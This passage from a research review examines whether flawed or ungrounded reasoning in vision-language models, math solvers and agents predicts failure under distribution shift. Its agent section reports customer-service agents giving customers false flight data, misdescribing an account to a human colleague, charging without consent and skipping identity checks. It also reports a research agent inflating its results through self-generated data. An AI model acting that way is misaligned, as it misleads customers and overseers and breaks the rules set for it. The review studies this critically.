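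Occasional random mistakes could produce most of the gap, even if none of the correct answers rested on the wrong evidence. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, will get all four prompts in a family right about 89% of the time. At 96%, the figure is 85%. The gap therefore doesn't establish that about one family in seven contains a correct answer that rests on the wrong evidence and fails when the question changes. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require checking what the models relied on in the versions they got right, and Kelly and colleagues' scores measure only whether the answers were correct.

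## Comparing models: does better grounding go with smaller losses

Rahman and colleagues report that models with better-grounded reasoning keep more of their performance after a shift, a result they call a "behavioral law". Their study is the most direct test of this claim so far.

They compared eight vision-language models on three long tasks: answering questions about video clips (STAR), finding a way through buildings (R2R), and carrying out multi-step household instructions (TEACh). The shifted tests used kinds of action and object, houses and recipes that the ordinary tests did not contain. The step grounding rate comes from the automatic checker described earlier, and is the average share of supported claims over a model's N reasoning steps:

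step grounding rate = (1/N) × Σ (supported claims in step i ÷ all claims in step i)

A step that mentions a red chair and a blue table scores 0.5 if the checker finds only the chair. The average leaves out the roughly 14% of steps that the checker can't verify.

Across 24 data points (eight models on three tasks), Rahman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between a model's grounding rate on the ordinary test and the performance it kept after the shift. They report a correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy on the ordinary test. They also checked that the grounding rate depends on the content of the reasoning. Random but grammatical reasoning scored about 18%, and swapping details such as "left" and "right" in the models' own reasoning lowered its score by 26 to 41 points.

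### Recomputing the result

The study's tables give every model's scores, so anyone can repeat the comparison. These are the figures for STAR:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Grounding rate | Points lost after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 62.3% | 48.2% | 13.6 |
| VideoChat | 67.8% | 54.6% | 11.9 |
| VideoLLaMA | 68.9% | 57.8% | 10.5 |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.4% | 62.1% | 8.6 |
| InternVL2-7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.9 |
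| LLaVA-1.6 | 73.2% | 65.4% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4V | 74.6% | 68.3% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 71.8% | 5.9 |

Better-grounded models do lose less, but so do more accurate ones. The correlation between two columns x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

which for STAR gives

accuracy and grounding: 246.28 / √(149.18 × 411.38) = 0.994

grounding and loss: −136.15 / √(411.38 × 45.66) = −0.993

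accuracy and loss: −81.22 / √(149.18 × 45.66) = −0.984

The other two tasks look similar. The last column below is the partial correlation, which measures how closely grounding and loss are related after controlling for accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy and grounding | Grounding and loss | Accuracy and loss | Grounding and loss, controlling for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.994 | −0.993 | −0.984 | −0.79 |
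| R2R | 0.991 | −0.973 | −0.983 | +0.06 |
| TEACh | 0.994 | −0.941 | −0.915 | −0.71 |

On all three tasks, the eight models rank in the same order by accuracy as by grounding. Anyone using the grounding rate to pick the better of two models would therefore have picked the one with the higher ordinary test score.

The partial correlations for STAR and TEACh depend on tiny differences in grounding rates, which weakens them as evidence that grounding adds something beyond accuracy. On STAR, a straight line based on accuracy predicts seven of the eight models' grounding rates to within 1 point and the other to within 1.7. Any sign that grounding matters separately from accuracy has to come from those residuals, and changing the checker's detectors moved the grounding rate itself by up to 8%. With eight models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.97 to −0.08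 on STAR, from −0.95 to 0.10 on TEACh and from −0.73 to 0.78 on R2R.

One model, VideoChat, also has a large influence. It is somewhat worse grounded than its accuracy would suggest, and it loses somewhat more. Without it, the partial correlation shrinks to −0.32 on STAR and −0.21 on TEACh. So the data are about equally consistent with grounding protecting models from shifts and with better models simply being better at everything.

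The two measures are probably so close because the grounding rate covers the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones. A model that often mistakes a chair for a table will make more false claims and get more questions wrong, so the rate may partly be another measure of how well the model sees. The ungrounded share of *correct* answers would be a better test, since it doesn't automatically rise with the number of mistakes.

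The reported correlation of 0.83 is hard to reproduce. Pooling all 24 data points from the tables gives a correlation of 0.95 between grounding and the share of accuracy kept, or −0.68 between grounding and accuracy points lost. Rahman and colleagues may have defined retained performance differently. The 24 data points also include each model three times, so they carry less information than 24 separate models would.

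### Matching models for size and accuracy

Rahman and colleagues anticipated the objection that grounding only reflects general ability. They point to five models of roughly 7 billion parameters each, whose grounding rates on STAR differ by up to 10.8 points "despite similar accuracy". Among these models, they report a correlation of 0.78 between grounding and performance kept. But matching the models for size did not match them for accuracy, which ranges from 67.8% to 73.2% and has a correlation of 0.996 with grounding on STAR.

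They also say that in every pair of models within 1 point of each other in accuracy, the better-grounded model degrades 4–7% less. This is the right comparison, but the tables don't support the claim. In three of the five such pairs, the better-grounded model loses *more*. All three compare InternVL2-7B with Video-LLaVA, once on each task, and the differences are only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so they could easily be noise. The other two pairs, both on R2R, support the claim.

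Another of their experiments is better evidence that the rate is related to use of the picture. When they hid or removed relevant objects in STAR, GPT-4o lost 22.1 points of accuracy and CLIP-ViL lost 14.6. When they changed irrelevant things, GPT-4o lost 2.6 points and CLIP-ViL lost 6.2. GPT-4o, the best-grounded model, lost the most when the shift damaged the evidence, as expected from the earlier arithmetic, and the least when it didn't. This means any law connecting grounding with robustness has to specify the kind of shift.

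The study appeared in March 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier, and CLIP-ViL, with 151 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. Comparing current models with similar accuracy but different grounding rates would be much more informative.

### How well accuracy predicts by itself

A grounding measure has to add information beyond ordinary test accuracy, which developers already have. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed how well ordinary accuracy can predict accuracy on shifted tests. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on one test against its accuracy on the other. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a fresh collection of similar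 photographs, R² was 0.997. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and scored on the worst-performing region, it was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

Someone who knows a line like this can use a model's ordinary score to predict roughly how much the model will lose, but the loss doesn't have to be zero.

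The eight models in Rahman and colleagues' study follow the same pattern, with a correlation of at least 0.997 between ordinary and shifted accuracy on every task. On STAR, each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes with about 1.5 extra points after the shift, so the more accurate models lose less. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* treats such a strong correlation as a sign that a shift doesn't really test reliance on cues. By that standard, the shifts to new houses and new recipes probably test how models cope with unfamiliar things more than whether they relied on a cue.

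Developers need a grounding measure that helps them predict which models will do worse on new data than their ordinary test accuracy suggests. Such a measure would have been valuable for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

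### When accuracy points the wrong way

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on data from a new source. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each network many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. With longer retraining, for nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital's images, although the differences in ordinary accuracy were small.

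Earlier researchers had missed this partly because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared. They then found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five more data sets, including Waterbirds, where the background is a known cue. A comparison of eight finished models, with one version of each, can't detect a trade-off that develops during training.

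Bad labels may be another cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. They also found that shortcut features can have the same effect, and proved a bound on a simple linear classifier's error after a shift.

Finding such exceptions takes many models. Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy by less than 1%. They needed 610 for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for one collection of photographs. A study that must also separate grounding from accuracy will presumably need more than eight models.

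### Comparing models by their reliance on known cues

Researchers can also compare models by how much they rely on particular shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer a question by picking out words from a text. One known shortcut is to choose words near ones that also appear in the question. The researchers split an ordinary test into questions this shortcut can solve and questions it can't, then measured how much worse each model did on the second group. They repeated this for four other shortcuts and ranked the models by average reliance.

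The measure uses only ordinary questions, so it could be used to forecast results on shifted tests, though how accurately would depend on the test. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by reliance matches their ranking by score on each test. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.70 means that they agree on 85% of pairs.

| Test | Kendall's τ with low reliance on shortcuts |
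|---|---|
| SQuAD (the ordinary test) | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

On three of the five shifted tests, models that rely less on shortcuts clearly tend to do better. On NaturalQuestions, reliance on shortcuts barely predicts how the models rank. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in the last two tests affects the scores. They also found that models trained on the other data sets used many of the same shortcuts, so a cue can carry over from one data set to another.

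As before, the agreement on TriviaQA could come from general ability, because more accurate models already tend to rely less on shortcuts. Separating the effect of grounding from that of general ability would require comparing models with equal SQuAD scores.

A more recent experiment does separate ordinary accuracy from reliance on a cue. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked 16 vision-language models to count parts of animals and objects in 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other was edited to show an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored above 97% on both. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures, which accounts for 77% of their errors on those pictures.

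Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones. Two smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the edited pictures. These scores are with extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised accuracy on edited pictures by an average of 3.8 points in the four models retested. Choosing the model with the best score on normal pictures would therefore have been a mistake for someone who needed it to handle unusual ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. But as with Lan and colleagues' edited photographs, the same test measures both reliance on the wrong evidence and accuracy under shift, so the results don't show that one predicts the other.

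Other measures of how models reason may be less tied to accuracy than the step grounding rate. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer and tests whether a model's stated reasoning determines its final answer. Across combinations of model and task, the correlation between this kind of faithfulness and accuracy was 0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31. A model that faithfully follows a bad argument gets the answer wrong, which helps keep the correlation low. This measure could therefore rank models differently from the test score, but whether it predicts losses after a shift is a separate question.

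### Small losses and good results

A measure that predicted losses perfectly might still not identify the best model, because a model with a low score has less to lose. *CDH-Bench* (2026), which compares ordinary pictures with ones that violate common sense, makes this point about a model whose unusually small drop doesn't establish that it is better at using what is in the picture.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) tests systems that predict how road users will move. Their ranking by performance on shifted tests was close to the reverse of their ranking by stability. Every trained model lost more performance than a naive baseline did, but still performed much better in absolute terms. AutoBot had the lowest stability score but also the best collision rate.

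Stronger models do not always lose less, although they did in Rahman and colleagues' study. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after rewording the questions without changing their meaning. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. If a grounding measure had ranked the larger models higher on this exam, better grounding would have gone with bigger losses.

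## Mathematics: correct answers with invalid derivations

A pupil working out (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer must be −3 because the numbers are negative. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) use this example in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* to show how a correct answer can hide a misconception. The same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), when the correct answer is 3.

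The correct answer to (−a) − (−b) is b − a, and the rule gives this answer whenever a is larger than b, as in (−9) − (−2). If a teacher picks two different numbers at random, the rule works half the time, so predicting from the faulty working that the pupil will fail the next question of this kind would be wrong about half the time. It would be much more accurate to predict that the pupil will fail when b is larger than a, and will give the right number with the wrong sign.

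Imran and Bulathwela studied 20,964 answers to 15 questions on Eedi, an online platform for school mathematics. Experts had identified 343 correct answers that rested on a misconception. Two questions, the subtraction above and A/10 = 9/15, accounted for 71% of them. The equation 2y = 24 produced almost none, because misunderstanding equations doesn't lead anyone to 12 by accident. The number of ungrounded correct answers on a test therefore depends on both the numbers in the questions and who answers them.

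### Slips and unsound methods

Language models also make such mistakes when nobody has planted a hint in the question. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct answers step by step, and sorted the flaws into four kinds. The examples below are theirs. The last column is a judgment about what would happen if the numbers changed.

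| Flaw | Example | Effect of changing the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped reasoning | The model answers a competition problem without showing any of the calculations | Unclear, since the hidden method may be sound |
| Logical error, such as an unjustified assumption | The model assumes that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1, and doesn't explain why | Failure is likely if the assumption happened to suit the original |
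| Calculation error | The model gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847 | Failure only if a similar slip affects the answer |
| Conceptual error | The model misreads n$, a rare notation for a tower of powers | Failure is likely wherever the meaning matters |

Even an obvious mistake in a model's working may be weak evidence of how it will do next time. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and gets 12. Advani notes that it should have used 0.15, but the multiplication is also wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. The two errors would have to cancel out exactly, so a model that wrote this more likely got 12 some other way and described it badly. If so, it might well find 15% of 60 correctly.

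*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) separated harmless slips from unsound arguments in solutions by three frontier models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They gave 154 correct answers, 24 of which had a false statement in the working. In eight of these, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it later. Seven errors were in side remarks, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. Only two of the 154 correct answers came with an argument that didn't support them.

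One of those two questions asked how many values of a certain quantity lie below 14. The model assumed that the non-zero values come in identical pairs, and answered three: zero and one pair. The two non-zero values are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14. If the question had asked about values below 11.8, the correct answer would have been two, which the model's method couldn't produce because zero plus identical pairs always gives an odd count. The other question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

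### How common they are

The highest figures come from Advani, who collected 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Averaged over three tasks, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. Only one task, the school-level word problems of GSM8K, was mathematical, and its range was 44% to 63%. The other two tested general knowledge and science. Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

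That rule is stricter for short solutions than for long ones. One completely wrong step makes a four-step solution flawed, with an average of 0.75, but a five-step solution with the same mistake scores exactly 0.8 and passes. A two-step solution fails if one step gets only half marks. The average also doesn't reflect whether the mistake affected the answer, so the 44–63% must include some harmless slips. Qwen had the highest share although it was a relatively strong model, and Advani suggests that its longer solutions gave it more chances to make mistakes.

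The judges probably missed some flaws as well. Imran and Bulathwela gave Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than any of Advani's judges, competition solutions with known reasoning errors. It detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when the answer was right.

For their main results, Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check the solutions and let them ignore small errors that didn't affect the answer. They tested general-purpose Llama models and specialised Qwen2.5-Math models on three sets of competition problems (MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH). For the largest Qwen model, flawed solutions made up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems. On AIME, this share was higher for the general models than for the specialised ones. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped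 more steps and made more logical errors. Generating many solutions and choosing the best with a scoring model didn't eliminate the flawed ones.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. For 112 recent competition problems, the judges checked whether solutions with the right final answer also contained a valid proof. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy on final answers. Requiring a valid proof cut Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

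| Study | Models | Problems | Judges | Share of correct answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | School word problems | Three language models | 44–63% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition problems | Former competitors | Almost 30% for o3, 8% for Gemini |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very hard physics questions | Physicists and language models | 16% with any false statement, 1% with an unsound argument |

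Newer and larger models probably do produce fewer invalid derivations, but the studies differ too much for this table to measure the improvement. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a missing justification as an error, whereas a skipped step could be enough to fail a solution in the work by Wang, Yang and colleagues. The 1% figure is also uncertain. It is based on only two cases in 154, so the true rate for such questions could be close to 5%. The people and models who labelled the solutions knew the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

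o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar accuracy but very different shares of invalid derivations, so comparing them could help separate the effect of invalid derivations from that of accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison of vision-language models, accuracy and grounding were almost impossible to separate. If invalid derivations predict failure, o3 should lose more accuracy than Gemini when the problems are changed. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't test this, and some of o3's proofs may have failed only because it left steps out.

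### The same problem with different numbers

Many other researchers have tested models on altered problems, usually without grading the original derivations. In the best-known example, GSM-Symbolic (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

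Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. After adjusting for differences in problem difficulty, they found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

A model can also fail when the numbers change even if its derivation is valid. The small model phi-2 did worse on the variants when it calculated for itself, but not when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Its method was apparently sound but harder to carry out with larger numbers. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, the evidence became harder to use. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were repeating patterns from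 their training data. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Individual problems can also get easier when they are modified. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), one GSM-Symbolic problem asks how many hours a week someone spends writing to pen pals. A method that works through several rounds of code answered the original wrong in all eight attempts but a modified version wrong in only three of eight.

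Larger models still seem to lose a lot of accuracy on some tests of this kind. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, changed the numbers in GSM8K and MATH problems. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 97.3% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 97.0% to 73.8%. The drops on MATH were 28 and 32 points. But the answer key is wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants, so even a perfect model would appear to lose roughly that much. Zhou and colleagues report that excluding these items changed the drops only modestly.

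Some of the failures resemble the faulty subtraction rule. Suppose a school needs vans for 24 pupils and each van holds 6. Dividing gives 4, which is right. With 25 pupils, dividing gives about 4.2, but the school needs 5 vans. A solution that never rounds up is incomplete even when its answer is right, as it is for 24 pupils. Zhou and colleagues found many such errors in programs that the models wrote to solve the problems. Automatically rounding the results raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K variants from 69% to 76%.

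They also counted what happened to each problem. Llama-3.1-8B solved 431 of 1,121 GSM8K problems in their original form but failed at least one variant. With 167 others it failed the original and solved at least one variant. The first number looks alarming, but each problem had about six variants and one failure was enough. If the wrong answers in the key were spread evenly, they alone would give about 39% of problems an apparent failure. (They probably cluster in certain problems, which would make the figure lower.)

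### Sisters, balloons and nonsense words

Another well-known test uses a single easy question. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that models' accuracy on this problem swung widely when only the numbers changed. The same models did well on control questions about the same kind of family, so they could evidently read the question and do the sums. The journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, both now old, did clearly better than conventional language models, but their results still fluctuated strongly.

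The obvious mistake here is to forget Alice, which always gives an answer that is one too low, so it can never produce a right answer for a wrong reason. A model that always made this mistake would score zero on every version, so the mistake can't fully explain why accuracy varies. The model may be using different methods for different numbers, or recalling some versions from training. Telling these apart would require reading the derivations behind the correct answers, but the rates that Nezhurina et al. highlight measure only whether the response was correct.

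MATCHA is designed to spoil a model's reasoning while keeping its answer right. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted meaningless text into questions and had models answer first and explain afterwards. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. The model correctly answers 16, but its explanation treats a nonsense word as a fourth child with 2 more balloons and arrives at 18.

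On GSM8K, this produced a right answer with wrong reasoning in 4% to 18% of the questions that the five models had originally answered correctly. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the reasoning, so these figures are rough. For Llama-3-8B, inserting unoptimised random text achieved 10%, compared with 14.7% for the full method. The published rates imply that the answer itself became wrong far more often, in 46% to 74% of the questions. The task was also very hard because the models had to answer before reasoning, and even the best model originally got only 25% of GSM8K right.

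MATCHA is poor evidence on whether flawed reasoning predicts later failure. The model gives its answer before its explanation, so it can't have derived the answer from that explanation. The flawed reasoning also appears only after the researchers have changed the question, so nobody could have used it as a warning. Jiang and colleagues' data on the answers that became wrong might be more relevant if someone checked whether the original explanations for those questions were weaker.

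The most recent of these tests leaves the question alone and puts irrelevant text in front of it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, with questions from four general tests that include mathematics and science. They ran each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the tests, but this hid larger changes in both directions. If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60% on one question and rises from 60% to 90% on another, its average stays the same. To capture this, they averaged the size of the changes and ignored the direction:

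instability = (1/N) × Σ |success rate with extra text − success rate without it|

The two questions in this example would give an instability of 30 points. After a correction for random variation, GPT-5.5's instability was between 1.4 and 4.9 points, depending on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 10 points on average for GPT-5.5 and 26 points for GPT-5.4. Both models had extended reasoning turned off in these tests. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable. At high reasoning effort, its calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

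Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tried to predict which questions a model's performance would change on when extra text was added. Ambiguous wording did not help, and neither did results from other models, because different models changed on different questions. The best predictor was inconsistency before the text was added, when the model got a question right in some runs and wrong in others. With inconsistency and change measured on separate runs, their rank correlation was 0.21. Inconsistency barely predicted whether the model would do better or worse on a question. They did not test whether the answers that became wrong had come from flawed derivations.

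### Do the flawed derivations predict the failures?

None of these studies' main results compare what happens to correct answers with valid derivations and correct answers with invalid ones. Research that makes this comparison problem by problem seems to be rare. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) has some of the necessary structure. It pairs each problem with a variant that the same method can solve and another that needs a harder method, and sorts the problems by which versions a model gets right. But this sorting ignores whether the derivations were valid, and a model can fail the harder variant after solving the original with a valid derivation.

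By Advani's score, 44% of Mistral-7B's correct GSM8K answers had flawed reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems, a Mistral-7B model's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 44.6%, a loss of about 28% of its correct answers. Even if every lost answer had come from a flawed trace, more than a third of the flawed traces would have belonged to problems the model still solved with the new numbers. This rough comparison ignores problems that went from wrong to right, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Still, it suggests that many of the flaws Advani counted were harmless, at least for the new numbers.

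If only about 1% of frontier models' correct answers rest on an unsound argument, as in the physics study, those answers can't account for more than about 1 point of any drop in accuracy, even if every one of them fails. The rest of any larger drop would have to come from other causes, such as arithmetic errors, misread problems, mistakes in the answer key, or methods whose weaknesses don't show in the written working.

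A direct test would start with correct answers to original problems. Experts who hadn't seen any variants would label each derivation as valid, slightly flawed or unsound. For the unsound ones, they would also work out what the method gives for new numbers, so that they could predict specific wrong answers, as Pfungst did when he made Clever Hans tap 14. The variants would need checked answers and numbers of similar size to the originals. They should include some where the faulty method fails and some where it still works. If the model uses that method, it should get the first kind wrong and the second kind right.

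Part of this would be easier with models that solve problems by writing code, because a researcher could run the original program with the new numbers. If the program gives the wrong answer, the original solution didn't generalise. The researcher could then ask the model to solve each variant from scratch and see whether it fails more often when its first program was faulty.

As with images, the comparison would also have to account for problem difficulty. Running each original problem 20 times, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang did, would show how reliably the model solves it. Researchers could then compare flagged and unflagged answers to problems with the same success rate. If the flag didn't improve predictions of later failure, a developer could skip the laborious reading of derivations and ask each question several times instead.

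The main obstacle to studying frontier models is that they produce few correct answers with unsound derivations. At a rate of 2 in 154, researchers would need about 7,700 correct answers to find 100 unsound derivations. They could reduce that number by choosing problems like (−8) − (−5), where a common mistake happens to give the right answer.

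## Agents that reach the goal by an unsound route

Frontier models may rarely use unsound arguments to reach correct answers to physics questions, but unsound successes seem common among agents. Two studies from 2026 report them in between about a quarter and more than four fifths of agents' completed tasks. The difference is partly due to what the researchers count, since an agent takes many actions to reach a result and its success can therefore be unsound in more ways than a derivation can.

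| What went wrong | Example | When it would lead to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong evidence | An agent blames a faulty table that it never opened | When the guess is unlucky |
| Skipped check | An agent cancels a flight and doesn't check that the cancellation went through | When a cancellation fails silently |
| Broken rule | An agent charges a customer's gift card without asking | When the customer objects, or the company blocks such charges |

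Outcome-only evaluation does not detect skipped checks, broken rules or wrong evidence. Of these, only wrong evidence makes a success ungrounded in the strict sense, because an agent that skips a check or breaks a rule may still have read the right records and drawn the right conclusion from them.

A skipped check can predict later failure, by the same arithmetic as earlier. The agent in the example relies on the system's confirmation message, which usually accompanies a successful cancellation but doesn't guarantee one. If 1% of cancellations fail silently, the agent is right 99% of the time, and a test with 50 cancellations will probably show no errors. If a software change raises silent failures to 10%, the agent's accuracy falls to 90%, while an agent that checks and tries again loses almost no accuracy.

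The case that broken rules predict later failure is weaker. Many rules exist for situations that rarely come up, such as a customer lying about who they are. A test may include none of these situations, so an agent that breaks these rules may pass it and fail later. But other rules have little to do with success, and an agent may keep breaking them without harming its results.

### Customer-service agents

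Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The benchmark mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The researchers added six requirements:

gated success = success × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

Each I is 1 if the agent met a requirement throughout the conversation and 0 if it didn't. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data correctly, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A single lapse, however minor, turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call a success with any such lapse a "corrupt success".

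About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% of Mistral-Large-3's on the shop tasks and 78% on the airline tasks. Gating, which excludes corrupt successes, also changed the ranking of models. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% to 61%) but a lower gated success rate (16% to 27%).

GPT-5 was the judge, although it was also one of the models being evaluated. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them. That is high precision, but reading only the flagged successes can't show how many violations the judge missed.

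Many corrupt successes are partial failures that the benchmark didn't check for. In one run, Kimi moved a customer to the correct flights, so the database was right, but it told the customer that one flight left at 5 p.m. when the airline's system gave 11 p.m. A customer who believed this would have arrived six hours early. False statements about data or policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's.

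In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, and then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". GPT-5 got full marks because it had looked up the account and had not changed the database. The colleague might well have paid compensation the customer wasn't entitled to, but the run ended before anyone could find out.

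The gate also misses some ungrounded successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour. An agent that guessed the right action, followed every rule and said nothing false would pass.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher rate of violations. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. They applied it to three older models' runs on a related benchmark, τ²-bench. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

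Most of these violations were probably harmless. Claude wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message 449 times, which was against the instructions. It also did sums itself instead of using the required calculator, in one case correctly adding $248 and $259. A more serious problem occurred only with o4-mini, which skipped a required identity check seven times.

Even when an agent skips a check, it may be one that nobody required. In the researchers' main example, Claude correctly cancelled two of a customer's seven reservations. AgentPex marked it down for not checking the reservations again afterwards, but that step came from a plan a language model had written for the task.

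Violations were so common that finding one in a run barely helps predict whether the run will succeed. Sharma and colleagues found them in at least 128 of Claude's 140 runs, including at least 80 of the 82 that failed. Runs with a violation failed about 63% of the time, compared with 59% of all runs. A graded score for how well the agent followed rules about its responses predicted failure better, with an AUC of 0.68 across the three models. But that score was based on the whole run and predicted failure in the same run, so it doesn't establish that a successful run that broke rules will be followed by a failed one.

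### A research agent that leaked the answer to itself

The clearest cases of wrong evidence come from agents that do scientific research. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of model and agent software. In one task, an agent running MiniMax M3 had to classify noisy waveforms. It made its own data set, using the formula

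V(t) = A(e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁))

A sets the height of the waveform, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly it rises and falls. The agent gave each class its own range of values for these numbers, generated waveforms and added noise. It then fitted the same formula to each waveform to clean up the noise, and gave the smooth result to a neural network. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%.

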